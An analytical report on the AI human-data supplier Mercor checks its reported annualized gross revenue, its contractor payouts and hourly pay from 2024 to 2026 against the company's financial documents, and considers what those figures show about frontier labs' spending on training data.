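# Mercor's reported revenue growth and contractor payouts, 2024 to 2025

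## What does Mercor sell, and what do its revenue figures measure?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with human data, meaning the answers, ratings, scoring guides and tasks that people produce for training or testing AI models. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded it in January 2023 to match engineers abroad with American startups. *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the first client paid $500 a week for a developer. Mercor passed roughly 70 percent of that to the engineer and kept the rest as its fee. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, the founders made their early matches by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. By mid-2023 they could no longer keep up, so they built an AI interviewer to screen applicants.

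Mercor's present business took shape in 2024 and 2025, when frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted specialists for post-training. Post-training follows a model's first training on bulk text and shapes how it answers and acts. Mercor already had a pool of screened professionals, and it began supplying the labs with doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies now buy the same services. As with the $500 developer, customers pay Mercor for other people's work, and most of the money goes on to those people.

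### From a lab's request to a contractor's pay

A lab that wants its model to reason better about medical diagnoses might ask Mercor for physicians. Mercor considers candidates' work histories and academic citations, and for a programming job it might look for developers who have contributed to open-source projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025). Each candidate does a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. According to Contrary Research, those whom Mercor selects go through an identity check and a background check, sign a confidentiality and intellectual-property agreement, and file a tax form before they log any hours.

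A physician on the project may then write a rubric, a scoring guide that breaks a good answer into separate criteria. For a patient with chest pain, one criterion might require the model to list a heart attack among the possible causes, and another might require it to order an electrocardiogram. A human grader or a second AI model checks the answer against each criterion, and an answer that meets only some of them earns partial credit. The score can serve as a reward, a number the model is trained further to increase. Rubrics in APEX, Mercor's own benchmark of professional work, averaged 29 criteria per task. Other experts rank several answers to the same question, write example answers for the AI to imitate, or build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise.

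In *When you go from $2 million a month*, Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) trace the billing process from the contract through work tracking and pricing to a ledger entry and a customer invoice. Mercor pays its contractors weekly. The engineers report that project leads recorded some completed tasks in spreadsheets outside the platform, and that accountants spent significant time before every billing cycle checking amounts by hand across different tables. Mercor's revenue figures are based on monthly billings, so at least some of the data behind them came from a partly manual process.

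### Annualized revenue

Nearly all of Mercor's headline figures are annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Companies and reporters also call it run rate or ARR. A month that brings in $8.33 million gives

$8.33 million × 12 = $100 million.

According to Gazetteer SF, Mercor reported monthly revenue of $83.3 million in early 2026 and again multiplied by 12 to give a run rate of $1 billion.

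Full-year revenue, the money a company actually earns over twelve calendar months, can be far lower when a company is growing fast. If revenue grows by a fraction *g* every month and the last month brings in *m*, the twelve months up to that point bring in

*m* × (1 − *q*¹²) / (1 − *q*), where *q* = 1 / (1 + *g*).

A company with $8.33 million in revenue in the last month of a year can truthfully announce $100 million in annualized revenue. Its actual revenue for that year depends on how fast it grew. The total is $100 million with no growth, about $62 million with growth of 10 percent a month, and about $25 million with growth of 50 percent a month, the pace that Contrary Research gives for Mercor in September 2024.

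ARR is a second difficulty because it usually stands for annual recurring revenue. Stephanie Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information, in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*, defines this as the subscription revenue a company expects over the next twelve months, based on its current monthly subscriptions. A subscription normally continues until the customer cancels, so this month's revenue is a fair guide to next month's. Mercor's customers buy projects instead, and when the physicians have finished their rubrics, the lab may order more, move to law, or stop. In April 2025, just after Foody announced $100 million in annualized revenue, Palazzolo called the growth impressive in The Information's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, but warned readers not to treat AI startups' revenue as they had once treated revenue from business software.

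After a security breach exposed Mercor data in March 2026, Meta paused all its work with the company indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. Foody says Mercor's annualized revenue still doubled in the months that followed, as other labs ordered more. Mercor's customers do come back, and their spending may well last, but annualized revenue cannot show whether it will, because it is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

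### Gross revenue, net revenue and the accounting test

Annualizing concerns time. A separate choice concerns whose money to count. Take an invented case in which a lab pays Mercor $100 for an hour of a physician's work and Mercor pays the physician $70. Gross revenue is everything the customer pays before contractors receive their part, here $100. Net revenue is what remains once Mercor has paid the contractor, here $30. Leaving aside smaller costs such as payment fees, the same hour can appear in a company's accounts in two ways:

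| | Gross reporting (principal) | Net reporting (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Expert receives | $70 | $70 |
| Reported revenue | $100 | $30 |
| Expert's pay counted as a cost | $70 | $0 |
| Gross profit | $30 | $30 |
| Gross margin | 30% | 100% |

Mercor keeps $30 either way, and only its reported revenue and gross margin change. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work.

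Accounting standards, not the company, determine the choice. Under paragraph B34 of IFRS 15, the international revenue standard, a seller is a principal if it promises to provide a service itself and an agent if it promises to arrange for someone else to provide it, as quoted in a staff paper of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Under the American rule, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board clarified in 2016, a seller is a principal if it controls the good or service before it passes to the customer, and otherwise an agent, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

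Control is harder to judge for a service, such as an hour of a physician's time, than for goods a shop owns. The 2016 update, which IAS Plus' *FASB issues ASU on principal-versus-agent considerations* (2016) summarizes, therefore explains how a seller can control something that another party supplies. The seller may have a right to the other party's service that lets it direct that party to work for the customer on the seller's behalf, or it may combine the other party's work with its own to produce what the customer ordered. The standard also lists signs of control, including being mainly responsible to the customer for the work and having discretion over the price.

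An agent may collect the full amount from the customer and still book as revenue only what it keeps after paying the other party, according to guidance from the audit firm Grant Thornton. Mondaq's *IFRS 15 Are You A Principal Or An Agent* adds that deciding whether a company is a principal or an agent takes a lot of judgement and a close look at the facts of the transaction.

Upwork, a Nasdaq-listed online marketplace for freelance work, uses both methods in one set of accounts. Upwork's *Annual shareholder report 2025* gives $4.03 billion as the year's "gross services volume", the total value of transactions on its platforms, and $787.8 million, about a fifth of that, as revenue. In its main marketplace, Upwork connects clients with freelancers and counts only its fees as revenue. In a smaller line called Managed Services, Upwork is responsible for the work and engages people to do it, so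 it counts everything the client pays as revenue. Some of those people are independent freelancers, so a seller that relies on contractors is not necessarily an agent.

Public descriptions of Mercor fit both of Upwork's models. Brazeal and Shimozawa call their employer a two-sided marketplace that bills customers "for access to the best global talent", and SiliconANGLE, citing Mercor's website, says the company charges a flat percentage fee. Both descriptions suggest that Mercor acts as an agent. Foody has described something closer to Managed Services. In June 2026 he was asked on the investor podcast 20VC whether Mercor's revenue was really gross merchandise value (GMV), the total that a marketplace's customers spend. According to a machine-made summary of the interview by Recall, he answered that Mercor hires and manages the experts, builds the platform they work on and delivers tasks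 to the customer. If Mercor is responsible for the finished rubrics and can direct the physicians who write them, it has a good case for being a principal. That would depend on the terms of its contracts, which could differ between customers.

### The dispute over gross reporting

In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that investors had offered to value Mercor at $10 billion or more, on annualized revenue above $450 million. SiliconANGLE's account of the story noted that this revenue was the total customers paid, and that Mercor passed a significant part of it on to its experts. Foody told TechCrunch that the figure included contractors' pay. He defended the practice by saying that audit firms recommend it and that Surge AI and Scale AI, two rival suppliers of training data, report revenue the same way.

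Critics object that most readers take "revenue" to mean the company's own income. The Next Web raised this objection in July 2026, when Mercor was seeking a $20 billion valuation on annualized revenue that Foody put at more than $2 billion. According to the article, contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what Mercor bills, which leaves the company $600 million to $800 million. Investors would be paying about 10 times annualized gross revenue, or 25 to 33 times what remains after contractors are paid.

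Foody's first argument is right if Mercor is a principal, because the standard then requires gross reporting. In that case, the smaller sum that The Next Web calls Mercor's own revenue is closer to gross profit. But the argument does not establish that Mercor is a principal, and an auditor who concluded that it was an agent would have to insist on the net figure. The second argument is about comparison. If Surge AI and Scale AI count contractors' pay as revenue, leaving it out would make Mercor look smaller than these rivals even if it did the same amount of business.

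The critics are right about how readers understand the revenue figures, and Mercor has done little to help those readers. Brazeal and Shimozawa's article gives the $1 billion run rate without the word "gross". A reader who set that figure beside Upwork's revenue would be comparing Mercor's total billings with a number made up mostly of fees. A fair comparison would use either what customers spend at each company or what each company keeps. By 2026 some coverage had become more careful. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* labels the company's sales "gross revenue".

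The net figure measures what Mercor has left to pay its staff, develop its software and reward its investors. The gross figure is a better measure of what AI developers spend on human data, because the lab in the example has spent $100 on an hour of a physician's work regardless of how Mercor and the physician split it.

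## What growth and payouts were reported, and by whom?

Mercor's reputation for growth is based on two claims by Foody. In March 2025 he posted on X that annualized revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months. That September he told several interviewers that it had grown from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months. Both periods begin in April 2024. The September figure includes contractors' pay, and the March figure presumably does too. About half of the figures in between also come from Foody, and the rest from research firms and one press report.

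### Where the revenue figures come from

Mercor had reached $1 million before April 2024. Roytburg writes that the founders got there within nine months, which points to the autumn of 2023. *Mercor*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives $1 million for the end of that year. The business apparently stayed about the same size for several months, and Foody's count begins at the end of that period.

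Sacra has published two estimates of Mercor's annualized revenue at the end of 2024. Its profile gives $34.6 million, and Asplund's *LinkedIn for data labelers*, a separate Sacra note, gives $50 million. The profile's 2025 growth rate is consistent only with the lower number, so that is probably the one Sacra now stands by. KTVU's *3 Bay Area high school friends and college drop-outs* quotes Foody as saying that Mercor had recently crossed $100 million and had averaged 59 percent growth a month for six months. At that rate, the figure would have been about $25 million three months earlier and $6 million six months earlier. Growth was surely less even than that, so this is only a rough check, but it fits $34.6 million better than $50 million.

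Bloomberg's *AI Startup Led by 21-Year-Old Thiel Fellow Lands $2 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Foody expected $7 million in revenue that February, or $84 million annualized. Contrary Research gives an annualized figure of $75 million for the same month. The gap is not troubling, since Foody was forecasting a month that had not yet ended.

The $100 million claim followed in March, in an X post that The Information reported. TBPN Digest's *Mercor's 21-year-old founder* (2025), a summary of Foody's appearance on the technology talk show TBPN, repeats the claim under the date of March 20.

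No figure for April or May has surfaced. The next figures date from late summer. In early September, TechCrunch's report on investors' offers put annualized revenue above $450 million. Contrary Research dates the $450 million to October, which must be too late, because Foody was already claiming $500 million by mid-September. He gave that figure in 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025) and again three days later on TBPN, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025). The notes to another interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*, mention $400 million at 16 months and $500 million at 17, which would put the $400 million in August.

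| Date | Annualized revenue | Source | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| April 2024 | $1 million | Foody on X, reported by The Information | CEO's post; date found by counting back |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| End of 2024 | $50 million | Asplund | Outside estimate, same firm |
| February 2025 | $75 million | Contrary Research | Research firm's profile |
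| February 2025 | $84 million | Foody to Bloomberg | CEO's forecast of $7 million for the month, times 12 |
| March 2025 | $100 million | Foody on X, reported by The Information | CEO's post |
| August 2025 | $400 million | Lenny's Newsletter | Notes to CEO's interview; date found by counting forward |
| Early September 2025 | Above $450 million | TechCrunch | Press report on investors' offers |
| Mid-September 2025 | $500 million | 20VC, TBPN Digest | CEO's interviews |
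| End of 2025 | $760 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |

The interviews add little independent support for the $500 million figure. 20VC is also an investment firm and says it is a Mercor shareholder, and Lenny's Newsletter carries a notice that its author may hold stakes in the companies he discusses. Both shorten the claim to "$500M in revenue", which readers could easily mistake for a full year's revenue. Mercor's 2025 revenue was only about $360 million, according to documents The Information later saw.

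### How fast Mercor was growing

If revenue goes from *A* to *B* in *n* months, the constant monthly growth rate that would produce the change is

*g* = (*B* / *A*)^(1/*n*) − 1.

For the March claim, this gives 100^(1/11) − 1, or about 52 percent a month. For the September claim, it gives 500^(1/17) − 1, or about 44 percent. The second rate is lower because monthly growth slowed to about 31 percent (5^(1/6) − 1) in the six months between the claims, when revenue grew fivefold. Annualized revenue still rose much faster in dollars, by $400 million in those six months compared with $99 million in the previous eleven.

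The average also depends on the starting month. Starting from Sacra's $1 million at the end of 2023 lengthens the period from 17 months to 21 and lowers average monthly growth from 44 percent to 34. That is still very fast, but starting in April 2024 makes growth look faster because it leaves out the months when the company had already reached $1 million but was not yet growing quickly.

Growth between March and September was very uneven. The agenda for the September 20VC episode includes the line "We Quadrupled Since Scale was Acquired", a reference to Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, after which some of Scale's customers moved their work to rivals. If Mercor quadrupled to $500 million after that purchase, its June figure was $125 million. It would then have grown by about 8 percent a month from March to June and about 59 percent a month from June to September. The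 second rate matches the pace Foody had reported for the winter.

Mercor gave a similar account of the summer in its recruiting text on the job site Wellfound, writing that its growth was accelerating and had averaged 11 percent a week in July, 18 percent in August and 19 percent in September. Compounded to mid-September, those rates multiply revenue nearly five times, which would put annualized revenue at the start of July at a little over $100 million, about the same as in March.

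A spring lull would fit what Foody said about his business at the time. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the March TBPN interview, he said a lab working on mathematics might suddenly need many mathematicians and then wind the project down. He also said he paid more attention to what the most sophisticated labs planned to invest in next than to current revenue. Still, the evidence for the lull is thin, consisting of one loose word, "quadrupled", and three weekly averages, all from Mercor's side.

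The weekly rates fit less well with the August reading. At 18 or 19 percent a week, revenue would roughly double in a month, but a rise from $400 million to $500 million is only 25 percent and would take about nine days. Foody's "16 months" and "17 months" may have been a week or two apart.

When revenue grows this fast, the annualized figure also depends on whether a company uses its latest month or only its latest week. With revenue growing 19 percent a week, a figure based on the latest week is about 27 percent higher than one based on the latest four, so $500 million by the first method would be about $390 million by the second. Mercor's recruiting text uses the phrase "revenue run rate", which could mean either.

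Growth did not continue at the reported weekly pace, whatever the weekly figures measured. At 19 percent a week, $500 million would become $1 billion in four weeks. Sacra estimates $760 million for the end of December, which implies growth of about 15 percent a month after September, and Brazeal and Shimozawa say Mercor reached $1 billion in early 2026.

### Payouts, contractors and hourly pay

On October 27, 2025, the day Mercor announced its $10 billion valuation, Foody returned to TBPN and said the company was paying its experts over $1.5 million a day, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025). Business Insider's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* (2025) repeated the figure the next day, citing the TBPN interview, and reported that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors, citing a LinkedIn post by the company. Foody did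 not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Contrary Research reports average pay of $85 an hour as of October, and Sacra puts the average above $85.

All three numbers come only from Mercor. Business Insider attributes its two to the company and its chief executive, and Sacra describes the payout and pay figures in its profile as disclosures. No contractor survey, payment record or outside estimate supports them. Mercor repeats the payout claim in a job listing, which states that over 30,000 experts "collectively earn over $1.5 million a day". Such repetition can make the numbers look better established than they are.

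Mercor pays contractors weekly, so the daily amount is an average. For May 2026, Brazeal and Shimozawa report payouts of over $2 million a day and over $14 million a week, so they divided the weekly total by seven. If Foody did the same in October, Mercor was paying out at least $10.5 million a week.

The contractor count is harder to establish because the company has changed its wording. Business Insider reported that Mercor "currently has" over 30,000 contractors. The job listing describes the 30,000 as experts "in our network". Seven months later, Brazeal and Shimozawa again reported more than 30,000, but described them as "weekly active" contractors. In November 2026, Foody said the network had more than five million experts, which cannot be the same kind of count as the job listing's 30,000. The weekly definition is the most useful of the three because it covers people who were recently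 at work, but it does not appear in Business Insider's account of Mercor's October LinkedIn post.

The later claims are all higher. On a company page that predates the November 2026 funding round and still lists a $10 billion valuation, Mercor says it pays out $4 million every day and that pay averages more than $95 an hour.

### Funding rounds and profit

Several of these figures appeared alongside news of a funding round, when a company has particular reason to publicize its growth. The table pairs each valuation with the annualized revenue figure closest in date. The September 2024 revenue figure, roughly $6 million, is worked back from Foody's 59 percent.

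| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (Series A) | About $32 million | $250 million | About $6 million | About 40 |
| February 2025 (Series B) | $100 million | $2 billion | $84 million | 24 |
| October 2025 (Series C) | $350 million | $10 billion | $500 million | 20 |

Sacra puts Mercor's total funding through 2025 at $486 million. Subtracting the two later rounds and the $3.6 million that KTVU reports for 2023 leaves the Series A amount. Benchmark led the Series A, according to Asplund, and Felicis led the next two rounds. Foody (2025) announced the third of these rounds in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, noting that the valuation was five times that of the Series B.

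The Information dates the $2 billion valuation to autumn 2024, but Bloomberg reported it as new in February 2025, and Sacra also gives February. The valuation was 24 times annualized revenue in February but would have been at least 40 times in the autumn, even on the higher of Sacra's estimates for the end of 2024. Foody told Bloomberg that he had not set out to raise money, and that investors approached him and agreed to terms within two weeks.

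He also told Bloomberg that he expected $1 million in profit on February's $7 million of revenue, or 14 percent of what customers paid. If contractors received about two thirds of the revenue, that profit would be more than 40 percent of what Mercor had left, which helps explain why Foody called the company "extremely profitable" to KTVU. Sacra reports a profit of $6 million for the first half of 2025, without naming a source. That averages $1 million a month, the same as Foody's forecast for February, so profit seems to have been flat through the spring, and revenue may have been too.

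Hiring probably also held profit down. Mercor had 75 employees in February and planned to reach 100 by the end of the year, but it had 250 by September, according to TBPN Digest. Mercor nevertheless says in its recruiting text that it stayed profitable because it could not hire good people as fast as revenue was growing.

### Growth in 2026

Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion early in 2026, and 20VC reported it as $1.5 billion on June 1. It reached $2 billion later that month, according to Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Lazarus writes that revenue passed $1 billion in 2025, but Foody told her it had doubled from $1 billion in four months, a growth rate of about 19 percent a month. His account fits the other sources better. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October,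 or about 11 percent growth a month since June. On November 10, 2026, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. That valuation is less than seven times Sacra's October estimate, down from about 20 times annualized revenue a year earlier.

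## Do the revenue and payout figures agree?

In July 2026, Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein of The Information reported on Mercor financial documents that give revenue for whole periods rather than one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, "up 70% from all of last year", and about 91 percent of it came from foundation model makers. Dividing $614 million by 1.7 gives about $361 million for 2025, and rounding in the 70 percent figure could shift that by about $1 million either way.

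In a column in The Information the same day, Hornstein wrote that Mercor's growth had started with "just $10 million in gross revenue two years ago". She presumably meant calendar 2024 rather than the twelve months up to July 2024, when annualized revenue was still in the low millions.

The documents appear to be among those Mercor showed potential investors, so they are a better check on Foody's claims than another interview, but they are still the company's own account.

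At least one summary of the story, the Chinese-language *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), wrongly describes the 70 percent as growth over the same period a year earlier. If that were right, Mercor would have taken in $361 million in the first half of 2025, or $60 million a month, when Foody was claiming about $8.3 million a month. Sacra correctly compares the first half of 2026 with the whole of 2025. Revenue probably grew about ninefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

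### Adding up the months

If the annualized figures are right, monthly revenues for 2025 should add up to about $361 million. Mercor has not published a figure for every month, so most entries in the table are interpolated, assuming steady percentage growth between the reported figures. The reported figures are for December 2024 (Sacra's $34.6 million) and for February, March, late summer and December 2025.

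Which month the $500 million belongs to matters a good deal. Foody gave the figure in mid-September, when the latest complete month was August, but he may have based it on more recent weeks. The last column still assigns the figure to August and adds the spring lull implied by the 20VC agenda, with $125 million in June.

| 2025, annualized revenue in $ millions | $500M in August | $500M in September | $500M in August, slow spring |
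|---|---|---|---|
| January | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| February | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| March | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| April | 138 | 131 | 108 |
| May | 190 | 171 | 116 |
| June | 263 | 224 | 125 |
| July | 362 | 292 | 250 |
| August | 500 | 382 | 500 |
| September | 555 | 500 | 555 |
| October | 616 | 575 | 616 |
| November | 684 | 661 | 684 |
| December | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| **Full-year revenue (sum ÷ 12)** | **358** | **327** | **328** |

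If growth was steady and the annual rate reached $500 million in August, revenue for the year comes to $358 million, within 1 percent of the figure in the documents. Moving the $500 million to September lowers the total by $31 million, and slower growth in spring lowers it by about the same amount. Either change alone leaves the total about 9 percent short, which is a small gap for a series assembled from interviews, a post on X and outside estimates.

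Errors early in the year have little effect on the annual total. *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* in TechCrunch reports that Mercor gave the $75 million run rate in February, based on its latest month. That month may have been January, which would also fit the $7 million in revenue Foody forecast for February. Using run rates of $75 million for January and $84 million for February adds less than $3 million to the year's revenue. About 60 percent of the year's revenue in the first column comes from the last four months.

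The close match in the first column is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It depends heavily on Sacra's December estimate of $760 million, and Sacra's analysts may have considered the documents' total when making that estimate, since their profile also cites the $614 million and the 70 percent. Revenue could also have followed a different path to the same total. If the spring was slow, for example, the last four months would have had to average about $750 million annualized instead of $654 million.

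Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) cites a person familiar with the company as saying that Mercor passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, or $83.3 million a month, in September 2025. Four months at that level would have brought in $333 million, leaving $28 million of the total for January to August. About $19 million of that came in the first three months, so April to August would have averaged less than $2 million a month, down from more than $8 million in March. If revenue did pass $83.3 million in September, it must then have fallen steeply to fit the total.

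Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* credits Forbes for the number but places it in early 2026. That date also agrees with Foody's statement that revenue doubled in the four months to June.

The 2024 figures also agree with the documents. If annualized revenue stayed at $1 million until April and then grew steadily to $34.6 million in December, revenue for the year would be about $8 million. If it instead reached $50 million, Sacra's other estimate, the total would be about $11 million. The documents' figure of $10 million is between these totals, so it doesn't show which estimate is right.

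The annualized figures are somewhat too high for the first half of 2026. Steady growth from $760 million in December to $1 billion in February and $2 billion in June would produce $680 million over the six months, 11 percent more than the documents show. Because Mercor was growing so fast, a difference of a few weeks in dating the figures is enough to explain most of this gap. If Mercor reached $1 billion in March and the $1.5 billion that 20VC reported on June 1 was May's figure, the total would be about $622 million.

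### How much of the revenue went to contractors

Foody claimed that Mercor paid contractors over $1.5 million a day. At $1.5 million every day of the year, payouts would total $548 million, or 89 percent of October's annualized revenue of $616 million (the table's first column). If Mercor paid that amount only on working days, about 260 a year, the total would be $390 million, or 63 percent of that revenue.

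Sacra puts contractors' share of revenue at 60 to 70 percent, and 茄子's summary of the documents puts it at about two thirds. 茄子 also gives Mercor's gross margin as about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At a 27 percent margin, direct costs were 73 percent of revenue, so contractors received at most 73 percent in 2025, and somewhat less if those costs included items such as payment fees. The two-thirds share matches the 33 percent margin and may describe 2026 better than 2025. Either margin also confirms that revenue here includes contractors' pay, since the margin would be near 100 percent if Mercor reported revenue net of that pay.

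The October claim fits these shares only if it counts working days rather than calendar days. But the weekly total from Brazeal and Shimozawa implies that Mercor has since used calendar days. The same test gives mixed results for Mercor's later claims.

| Claim | Paid per day | Annualized revenue used | Share, 365 days | Share, 260 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Foody | $1.5 million | $616 million (interpolated) | 89% | 63% |
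| January 2026, Mercor's website | $2 million | $760 million (Sacra, for December) | 96% | 68% |
| May 2026, Brazeal and Shimozawa | $2 million | $1.3 billion (interpolated, for April) | 56% | 40% |
| June 2026, Foody | $3 million | $1.5 billion (20VC) | 73% | 52% |

Fortune (2026) reported the January figure from Mercor's website, and the June figure comes from a digest of Foody's interview on 20VC, where he put gross margin at 30 to 40 percent. Calendar days fit the two later claims better, while working days fit the two earlier ones. Mercor may have changed its method, or it may publish round numbers that it updates occasionally. Its daily payout figure stayed at $2 million from January to May, while annualized revenue rose by more than half.

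The October claim of $1.5 million a day can still be true for calendar days if revenue that month was higher than steady growth suggests. At a contractor share of 73 percent, paying that much every day requires about $750 million in annualized revenue. The slow-spring history requires the same average over the last four months of 2025, so revenue would have jumped in September and then stayed roughly level until December. Mercor's reported 19 percent weekly growth in September would be more than enough for the jump. This history is consistent with all the figures, but nobody has published the monthly revenue that would confirm it. If growth was steady instead, the October claim can be true only if it counts working days.

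On either reading, $1.5 million a day is far above the average for 2025. Contractors received at most 73 percent of $361 million that year, which is $264 million, or about $0.7 million per calendar day. The October claim describes only the last part of the year, so multiplying it by 365 would give more than double the year's actual payouts.

Mercor kept about $97 million in 2025 after direct costs, from which it still had to pay employees, software bills and other expenses. TechCrunch attributes the $6 million profit for the first half of the year to Forbes. If revenue grew steadily, it was about $68 million in those six months, and a 27 percent margin would have left $18 million. A $6 million profit would then mean Mercor spent about $12 million on everything else, which is believable given how fast it was hiring.

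Forbes reported in April 2026 that Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic on several projects, after a manager sent bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to his father and brother. Mercor said it recovered the money. Sums of that size are too small to affect the yearly totals.

Contractors' share of revenue is also unlikely to stay fixed. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 54 percent of revenue in 2027 and 44 percent in 2030, so payouts would grow more slowly than sales.

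### What the average contractor earned

Dividing $1.5 million a day among 30,000 people gives $50 each per day. Over seven days that is $350, or about four hours' work at $85 an hour. If Mercor meant working days, the total for a five-day week is $250, or about three hours' work.

Those hours are well below the ones Mercor describes. The company told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 percent of them in the United States. Fortune reports that some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. At $85 an hour, a weekly payout of $10.5 million covers about 12,400 people working 10 hours each, or about 3,100 working 40. Most of the 30,000 were probably not working in any given week. TechCrunch describes them as experts "on its roster", which would include people between projects.

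Over the whole year, $264 million shared among 30,000 people averages $8,800 each, or less if part of the money went to people Mercor had hired before 2025. Someone working full time at $85 an hour would earn $8,800 in less than three weeks.

Idle contractors are a less likely explanation for the 2026 figures, because the 30,000 people Brazeal and Shimozawa count were active each week. Dividing $14 million a week among them gives $467 each, or about five and a half hours of work at $85 an hour. Either typical contractors worked little more than half a day a week, or many earned well under $85 an hour.

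In September 2025, Foody put Mercor's average pay at $95 an hour and that of rivals such as Scale and Surge at about $30, but at least one large Mercor project paid far less than $95. In November, Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that Mercor had ended Musen, a project for Meta on which more than 5,000 people worked at its peak. Forbes (2025) interviewed five of the contractors and reported that they reviewed video and audio from Facebook and Instagram Reels for $21 an hour. Mercor then offered workers a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour. A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong.

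The average can be $85 even if one project pays $21. If 5,000 of the 30,000 contractors earned $21 and each person counts equally, the other 25,000 would have to average about $98, which is possible for a workforce that includes doctors and lawyers.

The $85 average is less plausible if it means total pay divided by total hours. At that rate, $10.5 million a week pays for about 124,000 hours. If 5,000 people on Musen each worked 10 hours a week, they would account for 50,000 of those hours and about $1 million of the pay, and everyone else would have to average $129 an hour. If they each worked 20 hours, everyone else would have to average about $357, which is hard to believe. Musen may have used fewer hours, because 5,000 was its peak number of workers and contractors told Forbes that Mercor sometimes paused the work and cut promised hours. If it didn't, the $85 is probably an average across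 individual contractors or job offers, and the typical hour of work paid less.

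## What do the figures show about frontier labs' spending on human data?

Mercor's gross revenue is what its customers spend, so it is also evidence about AI developers' budgets. The evidence is fairly direct because makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, paid about $559 million of Mercor's $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 91 percent.

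Model makers' share for 2025 is not public. If it was also 91 percent, they paid Mercor about $330 million of that year's $361 million. This estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed share, since 80 percent would still give $289 million and the figure cannot exceed $361 million.

The Information reported that Mercor has told potential investors its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was also a customer until it paused its work with Mercor in 2026. Mercor says on its web page *Frontier data for frontier AI* that its customers include the top five AI labs and six of the "Mag 7", seven of the largest American technology companies.

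The split between these customers is not public, so the total gives little information about any single lab's spending. A total of $330 million could come from five labs paying $66 million each, or from one paying $250 million and four paying $20 million each. Very uneven spending is plausible because single contracts can be large. Contrary Research reports that Meta spent $150 million with Surge AI in 2024 and that Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year.

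### Mercor's growth and the market's growth

With so few buyers, a vendor can grow quickly when one lab moves its work there from a rival. Most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals, according to Contrary Research, so they can switch easily. OpenAI, for example, dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and from Invisible, another supplier.

The largest such move followed Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion (Palazzolo and Weinberg, *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*) and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. Labs give their data suppliers unreleased model outputs and scoring guides, and Meta's competitors did not want a company partly owned by Meta to have theirs. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI began phasing out its work with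 Scale within days, although Scale had handled only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work. Newsio (2025) reports that Google and Elon Musk's xAI also paused their projects, and Contrary Research also lists Microsoft.

Google's departure from Scale may have mattered most. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* says that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Half a year of that budget would be $100 million, more than a quarter of Mercor's 2025 revenue, although Google could have taken the work to several vendors. The $200 million figure may be unreliable, because the same Sacra note puts Scale's annualized revenue at $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, while Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports that Scale reached a billion-dollar annual rate only in 2025.

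Scale's revenue nevertheless rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, the company told Forbes (*Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Scale AI (2026) says its data business grew strongly and did best in the second half of the year, after the Meta deal. Its post does not report how much Meta itself bought, which could have replaced some of what other labs withdrew. Some of the growth also came from outside training data. In Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Wang's successor described a move into applications and services with a focus on government, and Scale says its applications revenue more than doubled in the second half of 2025.

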